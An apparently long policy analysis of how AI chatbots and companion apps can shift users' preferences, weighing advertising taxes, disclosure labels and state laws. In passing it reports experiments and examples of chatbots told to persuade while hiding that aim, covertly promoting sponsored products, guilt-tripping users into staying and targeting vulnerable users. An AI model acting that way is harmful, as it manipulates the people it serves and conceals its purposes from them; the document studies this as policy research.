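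Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a single chatbot company that offers several plans, some with advertisements. They assume that advertisements make answers less useful, for instance by steering a user towards software that suits her less well. Some users of the free plan still gain, because advertising pays for a service they would otherwise not get. The plans in the middle get worse. This hurts even people who pay to avoid advertisements, because their next-best option is less attractive, so the company can charge them more for the same service.

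In some cases, a moderate limit on advertising is better for consumers than either no limit or a ban, because it makes the cheaper plans more useful without ending the revenue that funds them. Ji and colleagues leave out rival firms and keep tastes fixed, so any harm from changing what users want would add to these effects. They cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27% of whom said that advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation. If those users share less about themselves, the company will find it harder to target them, but people often don't do what they say in surveys.

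### What firms promise

Companies can also promise not to exploit their influence. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The company explained in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that an earlier version directed models to avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

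Respect for human agency seems to rule out a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving, but its implications are less clear for one so agreeable that users stop calling their friends. Much also depends on what the company rewards in training, which users can't observe. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as including some public commitments about the intent behind training, but outsiders would need access to the company's records to check whether it keeps them.

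OpenAI can also rewrite the document, and its business plans have changed before. More than a year before the first advertisements appeared, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company had "no active plans to pursue advertising", as Search Engine Land reported in *OpenAI has no immediate plans for ChatGPT advertising*. She left the option open, but her statement shows how little a company's present intentions tell users about its later ones. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* raises the question of how users can trust a model to put accuracy ahead of profit if the company trains it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which an auditor could test by comparing answers to the same questions with and without advertisers.

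A company that keeps its promises of restraint may lose users' time to rivals that have made none. Ichihashi and Kim show that when making an app more addictive is expensive enough, firms can all earn more by agreeing on a limit, because each spends money to take attention from the others. But any one firm could then gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept to it, so someone would have to enforce the limit.

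## Can preference change be taxed?

A tax can make it less profitable for firms to change their users' tastes, but nobody can calculate the right rate without first deciding which tastes to count. American states and cities have avoided that decision by taxing advertising revenue or numbers of users, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to what the products do to people.

### The right tax in a simple market

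In the earlier worked example, a single firm sells a subscription to people whose valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The subscription costs nothing to produce, and the firm can raise everyone's valuation by s by spending 1.5s² on persuasion. Without a tax, the firm chooses s = 0.20.

The firm takes account of its own profit but not of consumer surplus, so a corrective tax has to equal what consumers lose from a little more persuasion. By their old tastes, they lose in two ways. Any increase in s raises the price by half as much, and all the subscribers, who make up (1 + s)/2 of the population, have to pay it. The increase also raises the share of people who subscribe by half as much, and each new subscriber pays s more than the product used to be worth to them. Per unit of shift, consumers lose

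(1 + s)/4 + s/2 = (1 + 3s)/4

The firm's profit rises by (1 + s)/2 − 3s per unit of shift. Total surplus is highest where this gain equals the consumers' loss, at s = 1/13, or about 0.08. The tax equals the consumers' loss at that point, which is 4/13, or about 0.31. The firm would pay about 31 cents for every dollar it added to each person's valuation.

Some persuasion is worthwhile even when judged by people's tastes before they were persuaded, because the monopolist's price is too high. At a price of 0.50, people who value the product at 0.45 don't buy it, even though serving them would cost nothing. Persuasion leads some of them to buy.

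Judged by consumers' new tastes, the firm persuades too little. Each subscriber's valuation rises by twice as much as the price, so consumers gain (1 + s)/4 per unit of shift. The best shift by this standard is 1/3, and the government should pay the firm a subsidy of 1/3 per unit to reach it. If only consumer surplus measured by old tastes counts, all persuasion does harm, and a tax of 0.50 per unit stops it by making even the first bit unprofitable.

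| What counts | Best shift | Tax per unit of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus only, by old tastes | 0 | 0.50 |
| Total surplus, by old tastes | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Total surplus, by new tastes for all purchases | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Total surplus, by new tastes, with persuasion itself as a benefit | 0.33 | Subsidy of 0.33 |

The third row follows Dixit and Norman in using one set of tastes throughout, here the tastes that the untaxed firm produces. The welfare standard therefore determines both whether the government should tax or subsidise the firm and by how much. A regulator who thought the second and fourth rows equally likely to be right would choose a tax of only about 0.05, which would reduce the shift from 0.20 to 0.18.

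The answer also depends on how the persuasion works. If it makes non-subscribers feel guilty or left out, even a little persuasion lowers total surplus, and the tax goes back up to 0.50. The firm's accounts would not show which case applies.

### Taxing harm to the user's later self

Economists know more about taxing internalities. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2006), in *Optimal Sin Taxes*, studied taxes on unhealthy goods that some people consume too much of because they lack self-control. A small tax costs a person with good self-control very little, since the last packet of crisps she bought was barely worth its price to her. The same tax can greatly help someone who keeps eating crisps he will regret. If the government returns the revenue to everyone equally, people with good self-control can also gain, because they get back more than they pay in tax. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that the best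 tax can be large even when self-control problems are fairly limited.

To set the rate, a government needs to know the size of the mistake in money. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky estimated this for sugary drinks in *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019). They surveyed American households about nutrition and self-control, and used dietitians as a benchmark for well-informed choices. They estimated that the average household would buy 31% to 37% less if it had a dietitian's knowledge and no self-control problems. The price rise that would reduce purchases by the same amount measures the internality. After adding the costs to other people and adjusting for the effect on poorer households, they arrived at a federal tax of 1 to 2.1 cents an ounce.

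Poorer Americans drink more sugary drinks, so a tax on these drinks takes a larger share of their income. But if they also make larger mistakes about how much to drink, they gain more from drinking less, and this can justify a higher tax. Similarly, a tax on hours spent using companion apps would cost the loneliest users most. Some of them would benefit from using the app less, but others have nobody else to talk to.

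The same method gives a very rough figure for phone apps. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, paying participants $2.50 for each hour they cut reduced use by 39%. Using a model, they estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use. If use falls in proportion to the charge, about $2 an hour would remove that 31%. A typical participant would still use the apps for about 100 minutes a day and pay around $100 a month. A permanent charge would also weaken habits, so a smaller one might be enough.

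The method would be less reliable for AI products, because every ounce of a given drink contains the same amount of sugar, while an hour with a chatbot can vary widely. The user might spend it on a language lesson or on arguing with a chatbot that is pressing them to stay. The maker can also change what happens in that hour by retraining the chatbot. Researchers would also struggle to find an equivalent of the dietitians, because hardly anyone knows how using a companion app for ten years affects people.

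The larger problem is that the method treats an informed, self-controlled choice as the right one. A user whose tastes have changed may know all the facts, have excellent self-control and still choose the app over her friends every evening. An economist using this method would find no internality and recommend no tax.

A tax on hours would still give companies a reason to make free apps less compulsive. Users of these apps pay no price that a tax could raise, so a company that didn't change its app would have to start charging them or accept lower profits.

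### What could a government tax?

Besides taxing advertising revenue or time, a government could try to tax the change in tastes itself, or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

| Tax base | How closely it tracks harm | How firms could avoid the tax | Good uses it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change in tastes | Closely, but only after someone decides which changes are harmful | Test the product on people who are hard to influence, or train a chatbot to coach users' answers | Helping people learn to love music |
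| Advertising revenue | Loosely, through the motive to hold attention and sell goods | Charge users, or describe advertising income as something else | Free services for people who can't afford to pay |
| Time spent | Fairly well for overuse, poorly for tastes | Show more advertisements per minute | Long lessons, and company for housebound people |
| Tokens | Hardly at all | Give shorter replies, or put more text into each token | Programming, research and translation |

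Taxing a measured change in tastes would require a kind of long-term experiment that nobody has yet run, and even a well-run one might be too imprecise. Suppose people's valuations of an app typically differ from the average by $20 a month, and the maker raises that average by $2. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would measure the increase to within about $1.75 either way, so the tax bill could be close to zero or nearly twice what it should be.

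Time is much easier to measure than preference change. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a proposal for corrective taxes on technology companies that capture people's attention on social media. Such a tax would discourage endless feeds and chatbots that try to keep users from leaving. But a company whose assistant talks a traveller into a more expensive hotel in two minutes would pay almost nothing.

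A token tax fits the problem worst. An evening's conversation with an AI companion might come to 10,000 words, and software that writes code can easily process more than that in a single task. A recommender system that picks existing videos may not write any text for its users. According to Bornstein and Bedi, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood proposed a token tax to raise revenue and encourage efficient use, which are better reasons for having one.

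Even defining a unit of AI use is difficult. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, criticises a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that would tax "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data. Ten kilobytes hold roughly 1,700 words of plain text but only a small part of a photograph. If the tax depended on file size, editing one photograph could be taxed more than weeks of intimate conversation.

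Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxes are blunt instruments and may be unsuitable for addressing violations of rights, such as loss of privacy. If people have a right not to be manipulated, the same objection applies to taxing manipulation, because a firm that pays the tax can keep violating the right.

But Faivre and Cen point out that companies already know how to file tax returns and governments know how to audit them. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax by a simple majority, while many other laws need more votes. Faivre and Cen add that the revenue can pay for oversight, and suggest a database of mental-health incidents involving chatbots. A tax at the wrong rate could therefore still be useful if it paid for long-term experiments on how AI products affect people's tastes.

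### Proposals to tax advertising

The best-known proposals tax advertising revenue. The economist Paul Romer proposed a progressive federal tax on revenue from digital advertisements shown in the United States. The first $5 billion a year would be untaxed, the next bracket would be taxed at 5%, and revenue above $60 billion would be taxed at more than 70%. He would tax revenue rather than profit because companies can move profits to low-tax countries, whereas it is clear where people saw an advertisement.

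Romer wants companies to avoid the tax. A firm with $60 billion of advertising revenue would owe about $22 billion, but it could avoid the tax by switching to subscriptions. If it split into two equal firms, they would owe $10 billion in total. He also considered a schedule with a top rate of 50% that would raise about the same amount from the single firm. Splitting would then save $7.5 billion instead of $12 billion, so he prefers the higher rates.

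Acemoglu and Johnson recommend a flat 50% tax on companies with more than $500 million a year in digital advertising revenue. They compare it to the taxes that helped reduce smoking, and want it to end the business model of holding people's attention to sell advertisements. Romer's main concern is the political power of the largest firms. If the flat tax applied only to revenue above the threshold, it would give those firms little reason to split up, since a firm with $60 billion in digital advertising revenue would owe nearly $30 billion and save only $250 million by splitting in two.

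OpenAI would owe nothing under Romer's schedule and up to $250 million a year under the flat tax if its advertising revenue stayed at the August 2026 rate of $1 billion a year.

Neither proposal derives its rates from an estimate of harm, but the worked example gives some idea of what such rates might do. Suppose the government takes a share r of all the firm's revenue and doesn't let it deduct the cost of persuasion. The firm then pays the full cost of persuasion but keeps only part of the extra revenue, so it chooses

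s = (1 − r)/(5 + r)

A 10% tax reduces the preference shift only from 0.20 to 0.18. A 50% tax reduces it to 0.09, close to 0.08, the best level when judged by old tastes. Reaching 0.08 takes a tax of about 57%, and the firm then pays seven times as much as it would under a tax on the shift itself.

Production is free in this example, but chatbots use a lot of computing. Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax?* describes a company that makes $15 of profit on $100 of revenue and loses a fifth of that profit to a 3% revenue tax. A 50% tax would turn the profit into a $35 loss if the company changed nothing. Brookings also warns that platforms might raise their advertising prices. The tax would then fall partly on businesses such as local restaurants, and the platforms would have less reason to change.

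A model by Acemoglu, Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024) supports an advertising tax without requiring a regulator to choose between consumers' old and new tastes. In Dai and Koh's summary, platforms sell informative advertising to consumers who misunderstand what they are seeing. The advertising makes these consumers willing to pay too much because their beliefs are wrong, so a regulator can judge their purchases by what they would buy if they understood it. This argument covers misleading recommendations, but not a user who understands her companion app perfectly and has grown fond of it.

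An advertising tax also wouldn't affect apps that users pay for. The maker of the $12 companion app could train it to make cancelling painful and owe nothing, because both proposals exempt subscriptions. Commissions earned by assistants might also go untaxed, depending on how the law defined advertising. The tax would encourage companies with free chatbots to charge for them. Those companies would then have less reason to lengthen sessions but more reason to prevent cancellations, and some users couldn't afford to keep using the chatbots.

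### How the taxes have fared

Maryland passed the first digital advertising tax in the United States in 2021. It applied to companies with more than $100 million of global revenue. Rates started at 2.5% and rose to 10% for companies with $15 billion or more. The state expected about $250 million a year but collected about $93 million for 2022 and $82.5 million for 2023, according to Brookings.

The law also barred companies from passing the tax on to customers through a separate fee. In August 2025, a federal appeals court struck down this ban because it restricted what companies could tell their customers. A year later, the Maryland Tax Court struck down the whole tax and ordered refunds to Apple, Google and Peacock TV, as ABC News' *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026) reported. The state has appealed, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026).

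The ruling does not appear to create an immediate shortfall in the state's budget, because Maryland has been unable to spend the revenue during the litigation. WCBM's *Maryland’s $536M digital ad tax ruling* (2026) reports that $536 million is at stake.

One of the court's reasons was the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stops states from taxing an online service if they leave similar offline services untaxed. The court saw little difference, at least for now, between digital advertisements and those in print or on billboards, although Maryland had argued that digital advertisements target individuals and measure their reactions. Better evidence that this targeting and measurement change people more than a billboard does would strengthen both the economic and legal arguments for a corrective tax. The Act restricts only state and local governments, so it would not block a federal tax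 like Romer's.

Chicago taxes social media companies on their users instead of their advertising. Since 2026, companies have had to pay the city 50 cents a month for each active user after the first 100,000. The city expects $48.6 million for 2026, almost 57% more than its first estimate, according to WTTW News' *Johnson’s Proposed Budget Spends $66.2M* (2026). At that rate, companies are paying for roughly 8 million accounts. The mayor's proposed budget for 2027 would spend some of the money on a mental health clinic, crisis teams and violence prevention. The trade association NetChoice is suing to overturn the tax, so the city might have to pay the money back.

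The tax gives platforms almost no reason to change how they treat users, because a company owes the same 50 cents whether someone looks at the app for a minute a day or can't put it down. The amount is also tiny compared with the internality, which is roughly estimated at $100 a month. The tax makes more sense as a way to get platforms to help pay for mental health care.

Illinois plans two taxes from January 2027, one based on platforms' user numbers and one on digital advertising. The largest platforms would pay $165,000 a month plus 50 cents for each user above a million, and companies with more than $1 million of digital advertising receipts in the state would pay 10% of those receipts. WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Illinois Over Social Media, Digital Ad Taxes* (2026) reports that NetChoice has sued over both. Brookings lists Austria, at 5%, and Hungary as countries that tax online advertising.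 It also notes that Canada withdrew a planned 3% tax on digital services after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Most of the taxes that American politicians have proposed for AI itself are not aimed at preference change. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes one that would fund housing, infrastructure and care as automation spreads. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that some would tax the energy that data centres use. Virginia has already approved a tax on data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, includes a tax on "surveillance advertising", which comes closer to addressing preference change because it would discourage companies from using personal data to choose whom to influence.

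### Taxes or limits?

A government could also limit persuasion directly. In Dai and Koh's model of targeted persuasion, taxes and bans can reduce the harm to consumers but can't leave them better off, judged by their old tastes, than they would be without advertising. In the main example, a ban on targeting raises consumer surplus from −0.19 to 0.08. A complete ban on persuasion raises it to 0.125, and no tax can raise it further.

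A combination of limits can achieve almost the same result as having someone acting for consumers choose the persuasion. The regulator chooses a low target price and lets the firm persuade only people who value the product at somewhat less than that price. The firm may raise their valuations only as far as the target. It can then sell to more people if it charges less, and it can't use persuasion to support a high price. In the main example, the firm could raise valuations between about 0.07 and 0.27 up to 0.27 and persuade nobody else, which gives a consumer surplus of about 0.24.

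This policy benefits everyone else at the expense of the people whom the firm persuades. It also requires a regulator who knows each person's valuation. Dai and Koh present it as a benchmark, since a real regulator would know less and face political limits.

Their comparison leaves out what the government does with the tax revenue. In the earlier worked example, where the firm persuades everyone equally, consumers would have 0.130 in total if the government taxed persuasion at 0.39 per unit of shift and returned the revenue to them. That is slightly more than the 0.125 they get without persuasion, so a tax with the revenue returned can leave consumers better off than a ban.

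Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that uncertainty about the harm is not in itself a reason to prefer either a tax or a limit over the other. In the worked example, a tax of 0.31 and a limit of 0.08 produce the same shift if the regulator can predict how the firm will respond. If persuasion then turns out to be more harmful than expected, both policies are too lenient by the same amount.

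The choice between a tax and a limit matters when the regulator can't predict the firm's costs, which is likely if AI keeps making persuasion cheaper. Suppose the cost of persuasion in the example falls by two-thirds. Judged by old tastes, the best shift rises to 0.20, because persuasion now wastes less money. If the tax stays at 0.31, the firm chooses a shift of 0.38. If the limit stays at 0.08, the firm persuades too little, but total surplus is 0.391, compared with 0.379 under the tax. If the cost falls only by half, the tax does slightly better than the limit.

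Weitzman's general rule is that a tax works better when each extra unit does about the same harm, and a limit works better when the harm rises steeply. The harm from some changes of taste probably rises steeply. A user who becomes a little fonder of her companion app may lose nothing important, but one who gives up her last friend may find it very hard to recover. Ruan's view that no amount of entertainment can make up for severe isolation also favours a limit.

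Governments often let firms trade pollution permits, which makes limits cheaper to meet, and Bornstein and Bedi propose such a system for AI computing. Permits to change people's tastes would be more dangerous. Trading works well for carbon dioxide because a ton does the same damage wherever it comes from. Companies that traded permits for influence would use them on the people who were most profitable to target, who might also be the most vulnerable. The simulated therapy chatbot that learned to single out 2% of its users shows how concentrated the harm could become.

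Bornstein and Bedi also suggest that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model caused no safety problems within a set period. Under such a scheme, the maker of a companion app might have to show after five years that randomly chosen users, including those who had cancelled, still had friends. This would give the company a reason to follow its users for longer than any experiment has. But the company would also want the results to look good, so someone else would have to collect the data.

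## Do disclosure rules protect users?

Disclosure protects users when it gives them information that would change their choice. A notice that they are talking to an AI rarely does, because most of them already know. In one experiment, showing people a chatbot's instructions halved the chatbot's effect on their opinions. But disclosure alone does not undo a change in preferences that has already happened.

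### What each disclosure would have to change

A law could require the maker of a companion app to disclose that the user is talking to a machine, that someone paid for a recommendation, that the app carries a risk of compulsive use, or what the company trains the app to achieve. Each disclosure would have to work by changing a different belief the user holds.

| What the firm discloses | How it could help the user | When it wouldn't help |
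|---|---|---|
| She is talking to a machine | She stops thinking that a person cares about her | She already knew |
| Someone paid for the recommendation | She trusts it less and looks at other products | She can't tell how far the payment has distorted the advice |
| The app carries a risk of compulsive use | She decides not to start, or sets a limit first | She thinks the risk applies to other people, or already has the habit |
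| The company trains the app to lengthen sessions | She recognises an emotional goodbye as a technique, or picks another app | Every rival does the same, or she likes the result |

Disclosure has to come before the influence to protect users. Once a user's tastes have changed, learning what influenced them won't change them back, though knowing earlier could have helped her if she wanted to avoid the change.

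In Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive apps, the user who underestimated the app's addictiveness by half lost 15 cents an evening. A label that corrected her estimate before she joined would let her break even, because the firm would have to make the app less addictive to attract her. A label she saw only after joining wouldn't help, because by then her more impulsive side would be in control.

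### Labels that identify the machine

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

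Some earlier research found that labels matter more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But people can rate an argument as weak and still change their minds, and Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views changed.

Labels might work differently in a conversation than on a written message, so *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested them on a live chatbot. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies with each of 1,500 British adults, and was instructed to persuade them with facts and to hide that goal. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the one about hiding its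 goal.

| What people saw | Average change in opinion, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, 98% or 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to one. People who read the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

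A companion app's disclosure might have a weaker effect. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's purpose from the effect of learning that it was hiding something, and "we train this app to keep you subscribed" is less alarming than an instruction to hide the chatbot's purpose. The app may also have no such instruction to disclose if it learned during training which replies keep people talking. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may get used to the disclosure. They measured opinions immediately after one conversation, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure prevents lasting changes of taste.

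### Labels on paid recommendations

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested advertising labels on 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who each picked a book they could keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column of the table gives participants' average accuracy in naming the promoted books, with anyone who noticed no promotion scored as zero.

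| How people shopped | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

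The warning and labels reduced the share of people who picked a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard errors suggest the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. Even a 12-point reduction would leave the chatbot far more persuasive than the search engine. A label gives readers little reason to reject a book that sounds good, and they still depend on the same chatbot to describe the alternatives.

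After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead, and about a third kept it. The researchers then explained the promotion, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. Among people who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell just as much among those who had seen the labels from the start, so the labels may have had little effect the first time.

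Most people who had kept their book still kept it. This is closer to an informed choice than in most experiments on AI persuasion, but it doesn't show that their tastes had changed. They might still have believed what the chatbot told them about the book, and they were comparing it with a dollar instead of with other books.

### Warnings and reminders

Reminders about time spent seem to have little effect. According to internal TikTok documents that NPR reported on in 2024, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107 with a tool that prompts them after an hour. People whom Allcott and colleagues gave a tool for setting their own limits spent 22 minutes less a day on their phones' most tempting apps. The comparison is rough because the groups differed, but a limit helps people carry out a decision, while a reminder mostly gives them information they could easily get themselves.

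Researchers disagree about whether it helps to remind users that a companion isn't human. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that researchers who studied chatbot addiction think such reminders could help, partly because some users don't realise that chatbots aren't real. In University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argues that people confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them, and that confiding strengthens attachment. Reminders could also upset people who rely on a companion for support. MSUToday (2026) therefore recommends wording and timing them carefully.

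Neither side bases its case on an experiment with the reminders themselves. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, people who used warm chatbots became more inclined to think that AI is conscious. A reminder might address that belief, but the statement "I am not human" doesn't contradict it.

Older research on mandatory disclosure gives similar grounds for caution. In *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (2014), George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman reviewed evidence that people often overlook disclosures, avoid unwelcome ones or misjudge the risks they describe. In some experiments, advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest, and their clients didn't discount it enough. They also found that disclosure often changes what firms do even when customers ignore it. A company that had to publish "we train this app to lengthen sessions" might stop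 doing so to avoid bad publicity.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that people don't read most disclosures, can't understand many of them and wouldn't know how to use the rest. Each new disclosure also leaves less attention for the others. If a law required a warning whenever someone opened a social media app, a person who opened each of five apps ten times a day would see more than 18,000 warnings a year.

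### The rules in force

European and American rules focus on telling users that they are dealing with a machine, the disclosure that had the least effect in the experiments. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a better model. Those rules, which don't cover chatbots, require an advertisement to name its sponsor and explain how any personal data was used to target it.

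Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI, and some require repeated notices.

New York's law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. For users the provider knows are minors, California's law requires a reminder every three hours that also suggests taking a break. A teenager in California who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would never see that reminder, and an adult in New York with the same habit would see only the opening notice.

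All twelve laws also require providers to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. That could protect someone whom a notice wouldn't, because the provider has to act instead of leaving the user to work out what to do.

Four states have passed laws requiring health warnings on social media, and the trade association NetChoice has challenged all of them.

| State | What the law requires | Status |
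|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Information for minors about health effects. One option is a pop-up after an hour's use in a day or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., repeated at least every 30 minutes | Blocked by a federal judge in November 2025 |
| Minnesota | A mental health warning at every visit, for users of all ages, until they leave or accept the risk | In effect since July 2026, but the attorney general agreed not to enforce it immediately |
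| California | A health warning on social media | NetChoice sued in October 2026 |
| New York | A mental health warning on platforms with features the state considers addictive | NetChoice sued in November 2026, before the law took effect |

Minnesota's delay gives the court time to consider the case (MPR News, 2026). *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) covers the California suit, and *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) covers the New York one. These laws concern social media, so a companion app could fall outside them. Colorado's, for instance, covers only services where users can post things for other users to see.

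### What American courts allow

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. How much a state has to prove depends on the kind of speech. *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Martínez, 2025), which blocked Colorado's law, sets out the tests.

| What the state makes a company say | What the state has to show |
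|---|---|
| Purely factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech | Little more than a rational reason, under a case called *Zauderer* |
| Other commercial speech | That the rule directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Anything else | That the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is called strict scrutiny |

Colorado argued that its warnings were commercial because platforms exchange a service for users' attention and data, which they sell to advertisers. Martínez disagreed, because commercial speech usually proposes a sale, whereas the warnings weren't advertisements, didn't refer to a particular product and gave an opinion on a matter of public debate. Platforms also had no economic motive to display them, since warnings would probably discourage minors from using the service. He therefore applied strict scrutiny.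 He accepted that protecting children's health was a compelling interest, but concluded that the state could probably have pursued it while restricting speech less.

If a warning meant to reduce use works, it costs the company money. Under the reasoning about motive, that makes the warning look less like commercial speech and harder for the state to defend.

The Colorado ruling is preliminary, and courts in other states don't have to follow it. Minnesota argues that its own law does regulate commercial speech, according to MLex's *Minnesota moves to dismiss amended US court challenge to social media warnings* (2026). The state's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) compares social media companies to tobacco companies, which also invoked the First Amendment against warning labels. NetChoice's reply (2026) calls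 Minnesota's warning contested and cites Ben-Shahar's work on why mandatory disclosure fails. Calvert's *The Right Not to Speak* (2026) also considers such laws likely to be unconstitutional.

The tobacco comparison is weakest on the evidence. No one seriously disputes that smoking causes cancer, but researchers still disagree about how social media affects the average user's mental health. A state that required companion apps to warn "this product may change what you want" would have even less evidence to rely on.

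Other disclosures might be easier to defend. A notice that a chatbot is an AI states a plain fact, and a label on a paid recommendation concerns a sale. Disclosures of training aims would depend largely on their wording. An auditor can check the statement "We train this app to lengthen sessions", but "this app is designed to addict you" is an accusation. Even factual disclosures about software can face lawsuits. NetChoice has sued over another Minnesota law that requires platforms to explain their algorithms, which it compares to the editorial decisions of newspapers. MediaPost reported that the state agreed not to enforce that law against NetChoice's members before a ruling on an injunction.

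### Telling regulators and researchers instead

A firm could instead disclose information to people with the time and skill to use it. In September 2026, California passed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess their models' risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and undergo an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Audits would also make disclosures to users more reliable. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a firm could misstate its chatbot's purpose, and Salvi and colleagues note that outsiders can hardly check a system without access to its objectives and logs.

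An auditor of the companion app would first look at what the company rewards in training. The company's records should show whether the training score rises with session length, or whether the company keeps the version that retains the most subscribers. The auditor could then have test users say goodbye a thousand times and count the guilt-tripping replies.

Measuring the harm requires records of experiments on real users. Companies routinely run such experiments by giving different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups, with far more people than a scientist would use. The hypothetical trial described earlier, with 1,000 people in each group, could measure a $2 rise in what users would pay only to within about $1.75. With 100,000 in each group, the margin would be about 18 cents. Setting a tax requires an estimate of this kind, and a court could use the same experiment to judge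 whether the product caused a user's harm.

Existing logs record only behaviour, so they would not be enough. The company would also have to offer an informed choice, after a break from the app, to a sample of users that included people who had cancelled. A regulator could require the company to keep a randomly chosen group on a version not trained to lengthen sessions, so that researchers could compare that group with other users years later.

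The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms, and it lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. But a platform might disclose only that its system considers what a user has watched, without revealing whether the system is designed to increase immediate clicks or subscriptions over the next year.

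Giving researchers access to data would reduce users' privacy, because people tell AI companions about their marriages, illnesses and debts, and these stories can identify them even with names removed. A company could keep the conversations and release only averages, but averages can hide serious harm. If an app makes 2% of its users $50 a month worse off and leaves the rest unaffected, the average loss is only $1 a month. Researchers would need results for smaller groups, such as lonely or very young users, but individuals are easier to identify in smaller groups. To limit that risk, researchers could do the analysis on the company's computers and take away only results that cover at least a set number of people.

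Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping their training methods secret from rivals. An auditor could examine the details in confidence and publish only whether the company trains for session length, renewals or commissions. The public would then have to trust an auditor whom the company might be paying.

American law may also limit these reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against an earlier state law that made businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court objected that the state was forcing companies to give opinions about content, even though the reports went to the state rather than to users. California's new chatbot law could face the same objection. Requiring companies to hand over training objectives and experimental results might be legally safer, since these are records of what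 the company did.

Companies that must show regulators their experiments may run fewer of them, or avoid studying whether their products affect users' friendships. A duty to share data would therefore work better alongside a duty to collect it.

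## What does consumer-protection law forbid?

American and European law forbid firms to deceive or pressure their customers, but neither makes it illegal simply to change what a customer wants. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2026, would come closest by making firms offer an off switch for addictive features, even if they hadn't deceived anyone.

### The American test for unfairness

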